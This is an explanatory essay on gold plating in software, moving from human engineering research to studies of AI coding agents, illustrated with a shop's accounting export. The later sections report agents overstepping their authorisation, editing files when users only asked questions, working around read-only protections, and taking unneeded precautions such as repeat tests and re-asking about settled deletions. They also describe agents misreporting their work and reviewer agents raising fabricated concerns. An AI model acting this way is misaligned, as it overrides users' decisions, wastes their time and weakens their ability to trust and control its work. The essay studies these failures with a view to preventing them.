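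Once the owner has chosen, the draft may not be fit to keep. Engineers distinguish a throwaway prototype, which people use to learn what they need, from an evolutionary one, which becomes the basis of the product. The Aalborg teams wrote some code to learn from and discard. Discarding code is easier to accept when it took minutes to write, and the prototyping teams' lower robustness scores are a reason to consider it. The owner can keep the agreed examples and have the agent write a cleaner version that passes them.

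If three drafts give €100 and one gives €500, the owner shouldn't go by the majority, since runs of the same model can share a default interpretation. The accountant needs to see a file with each amount and say which one matches the books.

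## Why people build what nobody asked for, and what it costs

An export that passes the €500 test can still include a page of sales charts nobody asked for, because extra features seldom make software fail an acceptance test. Engineers have complained about such extras for half a century and have several explanations for them, but they know much less about what the extras cost.

### How gold plating became a recognised fault

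Fred Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, described one cause in "The Second-System Effect", a chapter of his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Architects, the people who decide what a system will do, keep their first system simple because they know how little they know, and they save their embellishments for next time. By the second system they are confident, and they tend to put in everything they saved. Brooks considers the second system the most dangerous one a person ever designs. In *The Mythical Man-Month (Part 2)*, a set of lecture notes on the book, Anderson (1999) adds that another symptom is improving functions that are already obsolete.

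Brooks also asks in *The Second-System Effect* what will restrain an architect's inventiveness if somebody else has to build the product quickly and cheaply. His main answer is careful communication between the architect and the builder. He was writing from experience and didn't measure how often second systems go wrong.

Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, ranked gold plating fifth among ten main sources of risk in software projects, two places below building the wrong functions and one above a continuing stream of requirements changes. The ranking is informed opinion, drawn from a survey of "several experienced project managers". Boehm recommended removing needless requirements, building prototypes, comparing costs with benefits and designing to a fixed cost. He also warned against programmers who code up their "neat ideas" and count on adjusting them later if they don't fit. He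 thought this usually worked for spreadsheets but led more complex projects towards disaster.

McConnell (1996), in *Classic Mistakes Enumerated*, listed requirements gold-plating and developer gold-plating as separate mistakes, as Construx later did. He thought marketing and development staff tended to be more interested in complex features than users were, so requirements gold-plating need not come from the client. He also noticed that people demand high performance more often than their projects need it. The shop owner would make this mistake by insisting that the export finish within a second when the accountant needs it only once a month.

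Needless requirements and programmers' own additions call for different checks. A reader can question a needless requirement because it is in the specification. A programmer's addition may appear only in the code, where tracing code back to requirements helps to find it.

### When extra effort buys little

In *Software Engineering Economics*, Boehm drew what a project gets for its effort as a curve shaped like a stretched S. Early effort produces little that anyone can use. Each addition then brings a large return, until the curve flattens. Boehm placed gold plating on the flat part at the top, where features make the job bigger and more expensive but turn out to be little help to users or maintainers.

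Suppose a builder charges the shop owner €50 an hour. The numbers below are invented.

| Hours worked | What the owner has | Total value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A connection to the order records | €0 | €100 |
| 4 | A correct list of orders | €600 | €200 |
| 5 | The list with a sales tax column | €800 | €250 |
| 9 | The list, the tax column and a page of charts | €820 | €450 |

The last four of the nine hours cost €200 and added €20 of value. The owner may still feel well served, because the whole job is worth almost twice what it cost. To see the loss, the owner has to compare each addition with its own cost.

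A builder can't stop whenever the next hour is worth less than it costs, because that would end the job during the first two hours. The rule makes sense only after the steep part, and the builder may not know when that is over, since only the owner knows that nobody will look at the charts.

### Growing attached to a feature

Brooks's account explains how surplus ideas get into a design. In *Over-Requirement in Software Development*, Shmueli, Fink and Pliskin (2012) investigated why people are reluctant to remove them. They suspected the IKEA effect, in which people overvalue things they have made themselves. Earlier experiments had found this effect with origami and with T-shirts that people designed on a computer.

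The participants were 212 third- and fourth-year engineering students at an Israeli university. They read about an imaginary system for remote banking and rated the importance of 16 features from 1 to 100. Then they all wrote a specification for the same feature, which the researchers had chosen because it was nice to have but unnecessary. Each student had either 10 or 30 minutes and either brief or detailed instructions. Afterwards they rated the feature again.

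The average rating rose from 70.77 to 78.11, and the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). But the change varied widely between students. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the average rise was roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a small effect.

The extra time and looser instructions made a significant difference only in combination. Among students who found the task unchallenging, half an hour with brief instructions raised the rating by 19.7 points, while half an hour with detailed instructions lowered it by 5.9. Shmueli and colleagues think people grow attached to work that is hard enough to engage them but not too hard to finish. That may be right, but judging by the standard errors, these two groups had only about 18 and 16 students.

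A bigger problem is that every student specified the feature. Without a group that only rated it twice, we can't tell how much of the rise came from doing the work. A student who thought about the feature for half an hour might have noticed a real use for it. The students also rated the feature in a list of 16 the first time and alone the second time. Before they started, they had already given this supposedly unnecessary feature 71 out of 100, so many of them evidently saw some point in it.

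*Explaining over-requirement in software development projects*, a 2015 article, also reports an experiment in which over 200 people specified an optional feature. It adds the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, as an explanation. The experiment may be the one already described, so the article may not be independent confirmation.

### Underestimating the work

People may also plan too many features because they think they have time to build them. We tend to underestimate how long a task will take, even when we know that similar tasks have overrun, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development*, Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2013) tested whether this fallacy leads people to include features that nobody needs.

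In one experiment, 75 engineering students received a list of 16 features for a robot that would build three towers from blocks on a conveyor belt. Two course instructors had independently classed seven of the features as essential, four as optional and five as unnecessary. Students playing developers estimated how long each feature would take them, and students playing consultants estimated how long it would take the developers. Half the students in each role also saw how long similar features had taken in the past, which totalled 43.5 hours. After making their estimates, the students learned that the project would last 18 hours and chose which features to include.

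| Average per student | Developers shown past times | Developers not shown them | Consultants shown past times | Consultants not shown them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for all 16 features | 25.4 hours | 17.7 hours | 31.0 hours | 17.8 hours |
| Features included | 11.2 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| Unnecessary features included, out of five | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Overall, the students estimated 23 hours and included an average of 2.13 of the five unnecessary features. Even those who had seen the past times estimated only about 28 hours. Students with lower estimates tended to include more unnecessary features (*r* = −0.398), and the estimates accounted for about 16% of the variation in how many they included.

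The planning fallacy seems to explain part of the result. Students who hadn't seen the past times thought, on average, that all 16 features would just fit into 18 hours, so they had little reason to drop any for lack of time. But among these students, those playing consultants still chose fewer than half as many unnecessary features as those playing developers, even though the two groups' time estimates were almost identical. On average across the experiment, playing a consultant rather than a developer reduced the number of unnecessary features by about 1.7, and seeing the past times reduced it by about 0.8. Shmueli and colleagues suggest that the developers were already somewhat attached to features they expected to build, though they didn't measure this. A client could easily apply the finding by having someone who won't build the software review the list of features.

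We don't know how far these results extend to real projects. Most of the students had no industrial software experience, and one experiment took about an hour, the other about half an hour. Nobody built anything, so choosing an unnecessary feature created no extra work for the student. Professionals might spot such features sooner, or they might be more attached to them after months of work.

The experiments also tested something narrower than developer gold-plating, because the students in both chose from lists the researchers had written rather than inventing features themselves. In the robot exercise, the customer had mentioned every feature on the list. The experiments are therefore better evidence about why people keep marginal features than about why programmers add new ones.

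Some motives for adding work are more ordinary, and better time estimates wouldn't stop any of them. Shmueli and colleagues, in their review of earlier writing, mention programmers who try to meet every future need and users who persuade individual programmers to build their favourite features. Contractors paid by the hour have a financial reason to do more. In one case, people with opposing interests in a project overloaded it with functions.

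### How much damage surveys report

The same review lists eleven kinds of damage, from late launches to the collapse of a company. Most are plausible, since extra code can contain defects and takes time away from the main functions. But a list of possible harms doesn't show how common or serious they are.

The 558 people who rated 42 common mistakes in Construx's 2007 survey did not consider developer gold-plating especially harmful. It ranked third from the bottom for severity, with 41% calling its effects serious or catastrophic, compared with 83% for unrealistic expectations. Feature creep was a more familiar complaint, and 69% said it happened at least half the time. McConnell, in *Why Requirements Weren't More Prominent in Construx's Classic Mistakes Survey*, reports that requirements gold-plating missed the top ten for both frequency and severity. He points out that respondents could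 have rated the requirements mistakes as severe but didn't. Gold plating also missed the top ten in NaPiRE.

Construx recruited respondents through its mailing list, discussion forum and McConnell's blog, and most were programmers or technical leads. They may have been lenient about their own additions, although Construx found no significant differences between roles. The survey also defined severity by the effect on delivering a project on time, within budget and with the expected features and quality. A feature that took a day to build and then needed maintenance for ten years would have little effect on that rating. So Boehm may have ranked gold plating too high, at fifth, as a risk to delivery, but the survey may understate the work it creates afterwards.

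### How much software goes unused

Writers often argue against extras by citing a Standish Group figure that 64% of features are rarely or never used. This figure, like Standish's statistics on project failure, has problems. Mountain Goat Software's *Are 64% of Features Really Rarely or Never Used?* traces it to a 2002 conference talk by Standish's chairman, Jim Johnson. Standish told Mountain Goat Software that the data came from four applications, which four companies had developed for internal use. That sample is too small to represent software in general, and it included no commercial products.

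Pendo (2020) reports an even higher share of rarely or never used features, 80% in the average product. It had far more data, collected automatically from many products. But Pendo sells tools that track software use, so it benefits if companies worry about waste. Frequency of use is also a poor guide to value, since a shop may depend on a tax report it runs once a year.

Eder, Junker and colleagues (2012), in *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, measured one system much more closely. The system predicts damage for the reinsurance company Munich Re and has about 150 expert users. For just over two years, with some gaps, the researchers recorded which methods (small named units of code) ran each day. They followed 25,390 methods through 19 versions of the program, leaving out tests and jobs that don't run in the live system.

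A quarter of the methods never ran, but only 7.6% of the nearly 10,000 changes during the study were to those methods. The researchers discussed a random sample of 27 such cases with one of the system's developers. In nine, the code really was unnecessary, and in four more, someone had already deleted or moved it. Counting all 13 as waste, Eder and colleagues estimated that 3.6% of maintenance was needless. Counting only the nine confirmed cases gives about 2.5%. Because the sample was so small, even when all 13 are counted, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 5%.

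They concluded that unused code was not a severe problem in this system, but they expected more waste in teams whose members change often. Most of this team had worked on the system since the beginning. The estimate also leaves out the effort of writing the unused code, which could be much greater than the effort of changing it later.

### Unused does not mean unrequested

None of these figures measures gold plating, because usage records don't show who asked for a feature. Much of the unused code at Munich Re was there for testing or to handle errors that hadn't occurred. Some of it was unused because of a bug. In one case, a check the company wanted on incoming data never ran, so inconsistent records could get into the database.

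A client can also request a feature and then stop needing it. Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues (2019), in *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?*, write that code becomes unnecessary when programmers write a new version and leave the old one in place, or when the interests of the people behind the system change. They describe the Munich Re result as a quarter of the *features* going unused, but Eder and colleagues counted methods, which include code such as error handlers that users wouldn't usually call features. In an earlier study of a business system, some of the same researchers found that 28% of features were never used. For over 70% of those, the lack of use surprised the people responsible for the system, who had presumably thought the features were worth having.

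Some companies even pay for custom features and then don't use them. destinationCRM's *Businesses Aren't Using What They Have* describes a study of log files from 60 organisations, none of which used more than half the functions in their large business applications. They also failed to use custom changes they had demanded. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive (2006), a significant proportion of the unused code was customised, which made upgrades take longer. The unused standard functions are weaker evidence, because a supplier sells the same package to many customers and each may need different functions.

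The opposite case is an addition that nobody requested but everybody uses. It would look like a success in the usage data even if the builder had gambled recklessly with the client's money. The charts might look like a success too if the owner began using them to plan stock purchases.

### The case for extras

Clients can't ask for something they haven't imagined. The shop owner may not know that the accountant's program can import orders directly, without anyone opening a file. A builder who knows this but says nothing because the request mentions only an export would meet the specification and leave the client worse off. Eder and colleagues also allow that speculative features may be justified in consumer software, where they can attract new buyers, but see no value in them for systems built to order.

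In Coding Horror, Atwood defends programmers who gold-plate. He thinks careless software is far more common than gold-plated software, and that someone willing to do more than the minimum could become very good with some direction. A capable builder may stop offering ideas if the owner forbids every addition. Atwood gives no figures for how common either kind of software is, but his point about motivation is reasonable.

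Good work can also look like excess. If the builder spends an hour making sure the export reports a failed connection instead of producing a half-empty file, the owner may never see the result. An error handler that hasn't run in two years isn't wasteful, because the failure it guards against could still occur. A client who pays only for visible features will probably get software that fails the first time something unusual happens.

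These arguments support suggesting extras and doing careful work, but they don't justify letting the builder decide alone, because describing an idea usually takes much less work than building it. If the owner can't judge direct import from a description, the builder can offer a rough version to try. It is better to ask before putting much work into the idea, since the banking experiment suggests that builders may value a feature more once they have worked on it.

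### Three questions about an addition

A builder or client can test a proposed addition by asking who wanted it, who will pay for its upkeep, and whether the client was asked. The answers for four possible additions to the export might be as follows.

| Addition | Who wanted it? | Who pays for upkeep? | Was the client asked? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning if the connection fails | The owner and accountant, who need a complete file | The owner | No, but the need is clear | Part of the job |
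| Direct import into the accountant's program | The accountant, once the builder explained it | The owner | Yes, with the cost | A new requirement |
| Simpler code with the same behaviour | The owner, who plans changes next year | The owner, who should save time later | Yes, if it takes more than a few minutes | Part of the job, in proportion |
| A page of sales charts | The builder | The owner | No | Gold plating |

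A builder should be able to name the person who wanted an addition. If the builder can only say "users might like it", they are guessing. The person can be someone who hasn't spoken yet, such as the accountant, if their work clearly depends on the addition.

People tend to overlook upkeep because it comes later and often falls to somebody else. If the charts take an hour to build and half an hour a year to maintain, they will require five hours of work over eight years. A coding agent might build them in minutes, but the owner still has to check them whenever the order records change.

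Asking the client doesn't guarantee that an addition is worthwhile. The companies that paid for unused customisations had agreed to them, and people readily accept something that sounds free. It's better for the builder to say how much work the addition would involve and ask about a particular use: "The charts would take an hour and need checking every year. What would you use them for next month?" If the owner has no answer, the builder can leave them out.

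## Keeping an AI agent to what was asked

A coding agent can build extras so quickly that the time they take hardly limits what it adds. About a tenth of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in real sessions involved work beyond the request, but benchmarks can also detect additions that no developer objected to.

### Why working patches come out long

A patch is the set of changes that a programmer or an agent submits to solve a problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divided the length of each agent's patch by the length of the reference patch that human developers had written for the same problem in SWE-bench Verified. They used only agent patches that passed the tests, and ignored new files, test files and anything not written in Python.

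For every model, more than 15% of working patches were over 1.5 times as long as the reference. Newer models tended to write longer patches, and models that solved more problems didn't generally write shorter ones.

Two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged why the longer patches were longer, and could choose more than one reason for each patch. The examples in the table are invented.

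| Reason | Share of longer patches | What it might look like in the shop's export |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy code | About 60% | Several steps to add up a total where one would do |
| Changes beyond the fix | 50–65% | Reformatting the invoice code next to the export |
| Defensive code | 20–30% | A check for negative order numbers, which the shop never issues |
| Too much documentation | 20–30% | A comment explaining every line |
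| Unnecessary structure | About 10% | A general system for exporting any kind of record |

The instructions to the judges favoured these answers. The judges had to assume that the reference patch was minimal and optimal, and to give at least one reason for the extra length, so they could never conclude that the extra code was necessary. But a reference patch is only one developer's solution. It may leave out a check that would benefit the project, or settle an open point in a way the request didn't require.

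The same two models also compared what the patches did. Only a little over 10% of all working patches changed the program's behaviour in ways unrelated to the problem. Many of the "changes beyond the fix" were therefore probably reformatting and similar edits, which take time to review but don't affect users. But the length measure doesn't count extra files, so an agent could add a whole dashboard in new files without increasing the measured length of its patch.

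### Precautions that nobody needed

Defensive code is hard to judge from the patch alone, because a check that is pointless in one project may be essential in another. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 200 pairs of tasks for 50 software projects. The tasks in each pair differ by one fact, which makes a precaution unnecessary in one version and is missing or reversed in the other. The researchers never phrased the fact as an order. For example, they might write that a document is the final version, but not that the agent should stop checking it.

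Four models ran in Claude Code and four in Codex, each three times on every version, for 9,600 runs in total. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, judged whether each run went beyond what the fact called for. Its judgments matched human labels in 96.5% of 200 cases.

Even when the fact was there, agents did unnecessary defensive work in 24.2% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers based the tasks on situations where agents had taken excessive precautions in real sessions, so rates may be lower in ordinary work.

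| What the fact establishes | Example of unnecessary work | Agents did it with the fact present | Agents did it without the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen | Backing up a file that the project can regenerate | 30.2% | 39.2% |
| Someone else deals with the risk | Repeating tests that run automatically on every change | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| How much checking the user wants | Running more tests than the user specified | 26.4% | 78.5% |
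| The user has accepted the risk | Asking again about a deletion the user has decided on | 19.3% | 54.0% |

The difference between the columns shows how much the fact changed what agents did. The last column doesn't measure unnecessary work, because extra checking can be sensible when nobody has set a limit. The fact made a large difference in the bottom two rows, where the user stated the limit or decision in the request, and much less in the top two, where agents mostly had to find it in the project's files. The type of risk also varied with where the fact appeared, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It still seems wiser for a client to put such facts in the request than to rely on the agent to infer them.

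Tests are little help in finding this kind of excess, since 92.7% of the runs that contained it passed. But developers noticeably preferred runs without it. Luo and colleagues had 20 developers rate 800 successful runs without telling them which contained unnecessary work. The developers would have accepted 38% of the runs with unnecessary work without changes, compared with 78% of the others.

### How much an explicit limit helps

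*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user doesn't spell out the scope. It used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that one included a passage about what the user had authorised. An agent counted as overstepping if it changed something, or read a sensitive file, without authorisation. The table shows how often Claude Code overstepped with three different models.

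| Model | With a statement of scope | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise from 0.0% to 17.1% as a result for Claude Code, but the runs used GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model. The researchers also picked the 76 scenarios by hand. When they varied five features of the scenarios at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A statement of scope probably helps, but in many situations it may not help much.

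Qu and colleagues see the result as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent might be matching its actions to the statement's wording without working out what the user would want. If they are right, the statement will do little about additions it doesn't mention, which could matter even to a client who doesn't care how the agent arrives at the right limits.

The software around the model can matter even more. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Across the models, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out.

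That isn't enough to recommend OpenHands. A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 combinations of agent software and model, and OpenHands running GLM-5 had the highest rate of overstepping, 57.2%. *SNARE* used different scenarios and some different models, and also counted unrequested files. Overall, agents overstepped in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, but the researchers deliberately steered the runs towards scenarios that caused trouble, so this isn't an estimate for everyday use. As in the first benchmark, the choice of agent software explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

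In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used more natural conversations. They took 100 real sessions from *SWE-chat*, cut each one off partway through, and had a language model play the user from that point on. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, a user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

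Some of these edits were trivial. A human reviewer checked ten cases and disagreed with the judging model on three, because the agent had changed only comments or documents. Those edits still counted under the researchers' rule, but many users wouldn't object to them.

In another scenario, the agent needed to change a file that was read-only. The three models tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried in any session, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13. This is good evidence that a specific prohibition can work, but a general request to avoid extras may not work as well.

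### Whether the human causes apply

Agents probably don't add features because they grow attached to them, as the students in the banking experiment may have done. An agent that starts each session without a memory of the last can't have spent months with a design. None of these studies tested whether agents overvalue their own work. An agent may keep building on an earlier choice because it is in the text the agent is working from, but a new session without that text would remove the effect.

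The planning fallacy, in which people plan too much because they underestimate the work, fits a little better. But an agent often has time for everything, so it may add a feature without misjudging the effort.

Training is a more likely cause, but the explanations are conjecture. Developers often train coding models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, such as code that passes its tests. If the reward depends only on the tests, a needless check doesn't lower it, and adding checks may occasionally prevent a failure. Over many rounds, this could favour models that add checks everywhere.

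Luo and colleagues suggest that agents carry thorough self-checking past the point where it is useful. They also cite a 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wondered what reinforcement learning was doing to models that seemed "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that stop a program. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot speculates that Kimi K3's "excessive proactiveness" comes from training on long tasks. Testing these ideas would require training similar models with and without a penalty for unnecessary work, which none of these papers did.

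Models may also learn the habit from published code, though this is also a guess. People who publish code can't know who will use it, so they have good reason to check every input. A model trained on a lot of such code might add the same checks to the shop's export, which only one program will use.

The model can't be the only cause, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved so differently in Claude Code and OpenHands. Although clients can't retrain a model, they can change its instructions and permissions.

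### Standing instructions against extras

Companies that build coding agents have already tried instructing them not to do more than was asked. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent systems, including the standing instructions the software gives the model. Six included instructions against exceeding the request. Claude Code's include "Don't add features, refactor code, or make 'improvements' beyond what was asked". Mistral Vibe's warn that code that looks redundant may be necessary, Hermes's rule out unrequested renaming and reformatting, and OpenCode's forbid new files unless they are absolutely necessary.

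Codex had such an instruction for an earlier model, but not for its newest ones. Pi, a deliberately minimal system, has none and leaves the matter to its users. Barbaste and colleagues think instructions are disappearing because models have learned the rules. The source code can't confirm this, because it shows which instructions a company removed but not why, or whether the models behave differently.

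None of these papers reports running the same models on the same tasks with and without the instruction, which would test whether it works. *ParanoiaEval* offers a hint, because all four Claude models ran inside Claude Code and their rates of unnecessary work still ranged from 11.2% to 58.7%. If that version of Claude Code contained the instruction, it didn't keep the rate low for every model, though Opus 5 might have done even worse without it.

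An instruction is also easy to mistake for a safeguard. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, the tool will fail if the agent hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. It's better to remove the agent's ability to make additions that would do real harm. For example, an agent with read-only access to the shop's database can't rename a column.

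### An export that arrives with a dashboard

Suppose the shop owner asks for the accountant's export and gets a correct file that passes the €500 test. The agent has also built a sales dashboard and set the file to be e-mailed to the accountant on the first of every month. It has renamed a database column from "paid" to "payment_date" to make the code clearer.

The owner could have reduced the chance of this by stating the limits at the start:

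> Build the monthly export we agreed. Don't change the database or send anything automatically. Do whatever else the export needs in order to work, even if I haven't mentioned it. If you think of anything useful beyond that, list it at the end instead of building it, and say who would use it and what it would take to maintain. If you can't do the job within these limits, stop and tell me why.

The second sentence names two things that could affect people or programs outside the export. The owner couldn't be expected to foresee a dashboard, so a general rule has to cover it. Collecting suggestions at the end avoids interrupting the work for each one. An owner who has already decided against a dashboard should say so, or the agent will probably suggest one.

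Once the work is done, the owner can ask the agent to list every change beside the requirement it serves, which is a small-scale form of traceability. The agent should quote each requirement in the owner's words, because in its own words it could easily justify an unrequested dashboard by claiming that it "supports the accountant's work".

| Change | Requirement it serves | Decision |
|---|---|---|
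| Selects orders by payment date | "The accountant goes by when people paid" | Keep |
| Adds a sales tax column | "She needs the tax separately" | Keep |
| Handles commas in customers' names | "She has to be able to open it in her program" | Keep |
| Adds a sales dashboard | None | Remove |
| E-mails the file every month | None | Owner decides separately |
| Renames a database column | None | Undo |

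For a doubtful row, the owner can ask which requirement would fail without the change. Rerunning the tests won't always show this. If none of the five test orders has a comma in the customer's name, the €500 test will pass without the third change, and the accountant will discover the problem later. An unexplained change may also serve a need that nobody wrote down, so "none" is a reason to ask about the change before deleting it.

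Engineers decide what happens to the rest through change control, which means nobody alters the agreed work until the person responsible has approved the change and recorded the decision. For the shop, a dated note is enough to record it. The monthly e-mail might be worth having, since the original request never said who would produce next month's file. But it would send out customers' details automatically, so the owner should decide who receives it and what happens if it fails. If the owner approves it, it becomes a new requirement with its own test.

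The renamed column is the most urgent problem, although it is the smallest change and the owner can't see it in the file. Other parts of the shop's software, such as the invoices, may still look for the old name. Because the new export uses the new name, the agent has to restore the old one, correct the export, run the €500 test again and check that an invoice still opens.

Owners who approve an agent's additions should ask for each one as a separate patch, so that they can later remove a dashboard, for example, without touching an export feature.

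None of these benchmarks tested whether such a list reduces extras. Its main advantage is that an owner who doesn't program can check six rows in a few minutes. But the list is complete only if the agent reports everything it changed, and agents often misreport their work. The owner or a programmer should compare the list with the project's own record of changed files, which doesn't depend on the agent's account.

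### When a reviewing agent asks for more

The owner could have a second agent make that comparison, but a reviewer can cause gold plating too. The reviewer has to comment on something, and the first agent may treat every comment as an instruction.

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes how speculative comments accumulated when one agent reviewed code and another criticised the review. In one case, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. A model then compared the comments with a human reviewer's and marked three of the five as fabricated.

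The opposite happened in another case. A critic raised a genuine concern, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without pointing to any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill conclude that agents asked to reach agreement tend to agree whether or not they are right.

They then changed the instructions so that the critic had to say whether its objection rested on specific code. If it didn't, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed the suspected bug, or drop the suspicion if the code refuted it. The agents received a score from 0 to 1 that combined how many of their comments matched the human reviewers' with how many of the humans' comments they found. Their score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewing agent. They devised the rule after studying failures on the same 100 code changes, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

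The shop has 600 orders a month, but an agent reviewing the export might ask, "What if the shop has a million orders a month?" If the coding agent takes this as a request, it may replace a short piece of code with a complicated system for processing orders in batches, and introduce a bug. Before anyone acts on a comment like this, the reviewer should show where the present code fails or which requirement it breaks. Concerns about what the owner might need later belong on the list of suggestions.

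### When the limits are too tight

An agent can also do too little. Wang and colleagues' judges thought that about 20% of the working patches left out something the reference patch did, though, as with the extra code, the reference may not have been right in every case. An agent also does too little if it adds only the payment retry a shop owner asked for and the retry charges customers twice.

Limits on what an agent may do don't necessarily reduce how many tasks it completes. In *ParanoiaEval*, agents completed an average of 94.1% of tasks when the fact that ruled out a precaution was present and 91.9% when it wasn't. But the researchers had made sure that no task required the precaution, while a client who writes a list of prohibitions might rule out something the task requires.

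In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, a project rule blocked the obvious solution. Kimi K3 tried to unlock a protected file, then reread the rule and put the change in a different file instead. That obeyed the rule, but it could leave related code in two places, and the user might have preferred to unlock the file.

The same could happen with the export. Suppose the shop's database doesn't record payment dates, and the owner has forbidden any change to it. The agent can't produce the file the accountant needs, and it may use order dates instead without saying so. That is why the owner ends the request by telling the agent to stop and explain if it can't do the task within the limits. The owner can then approve a new column for payment dates, because the export needs it.
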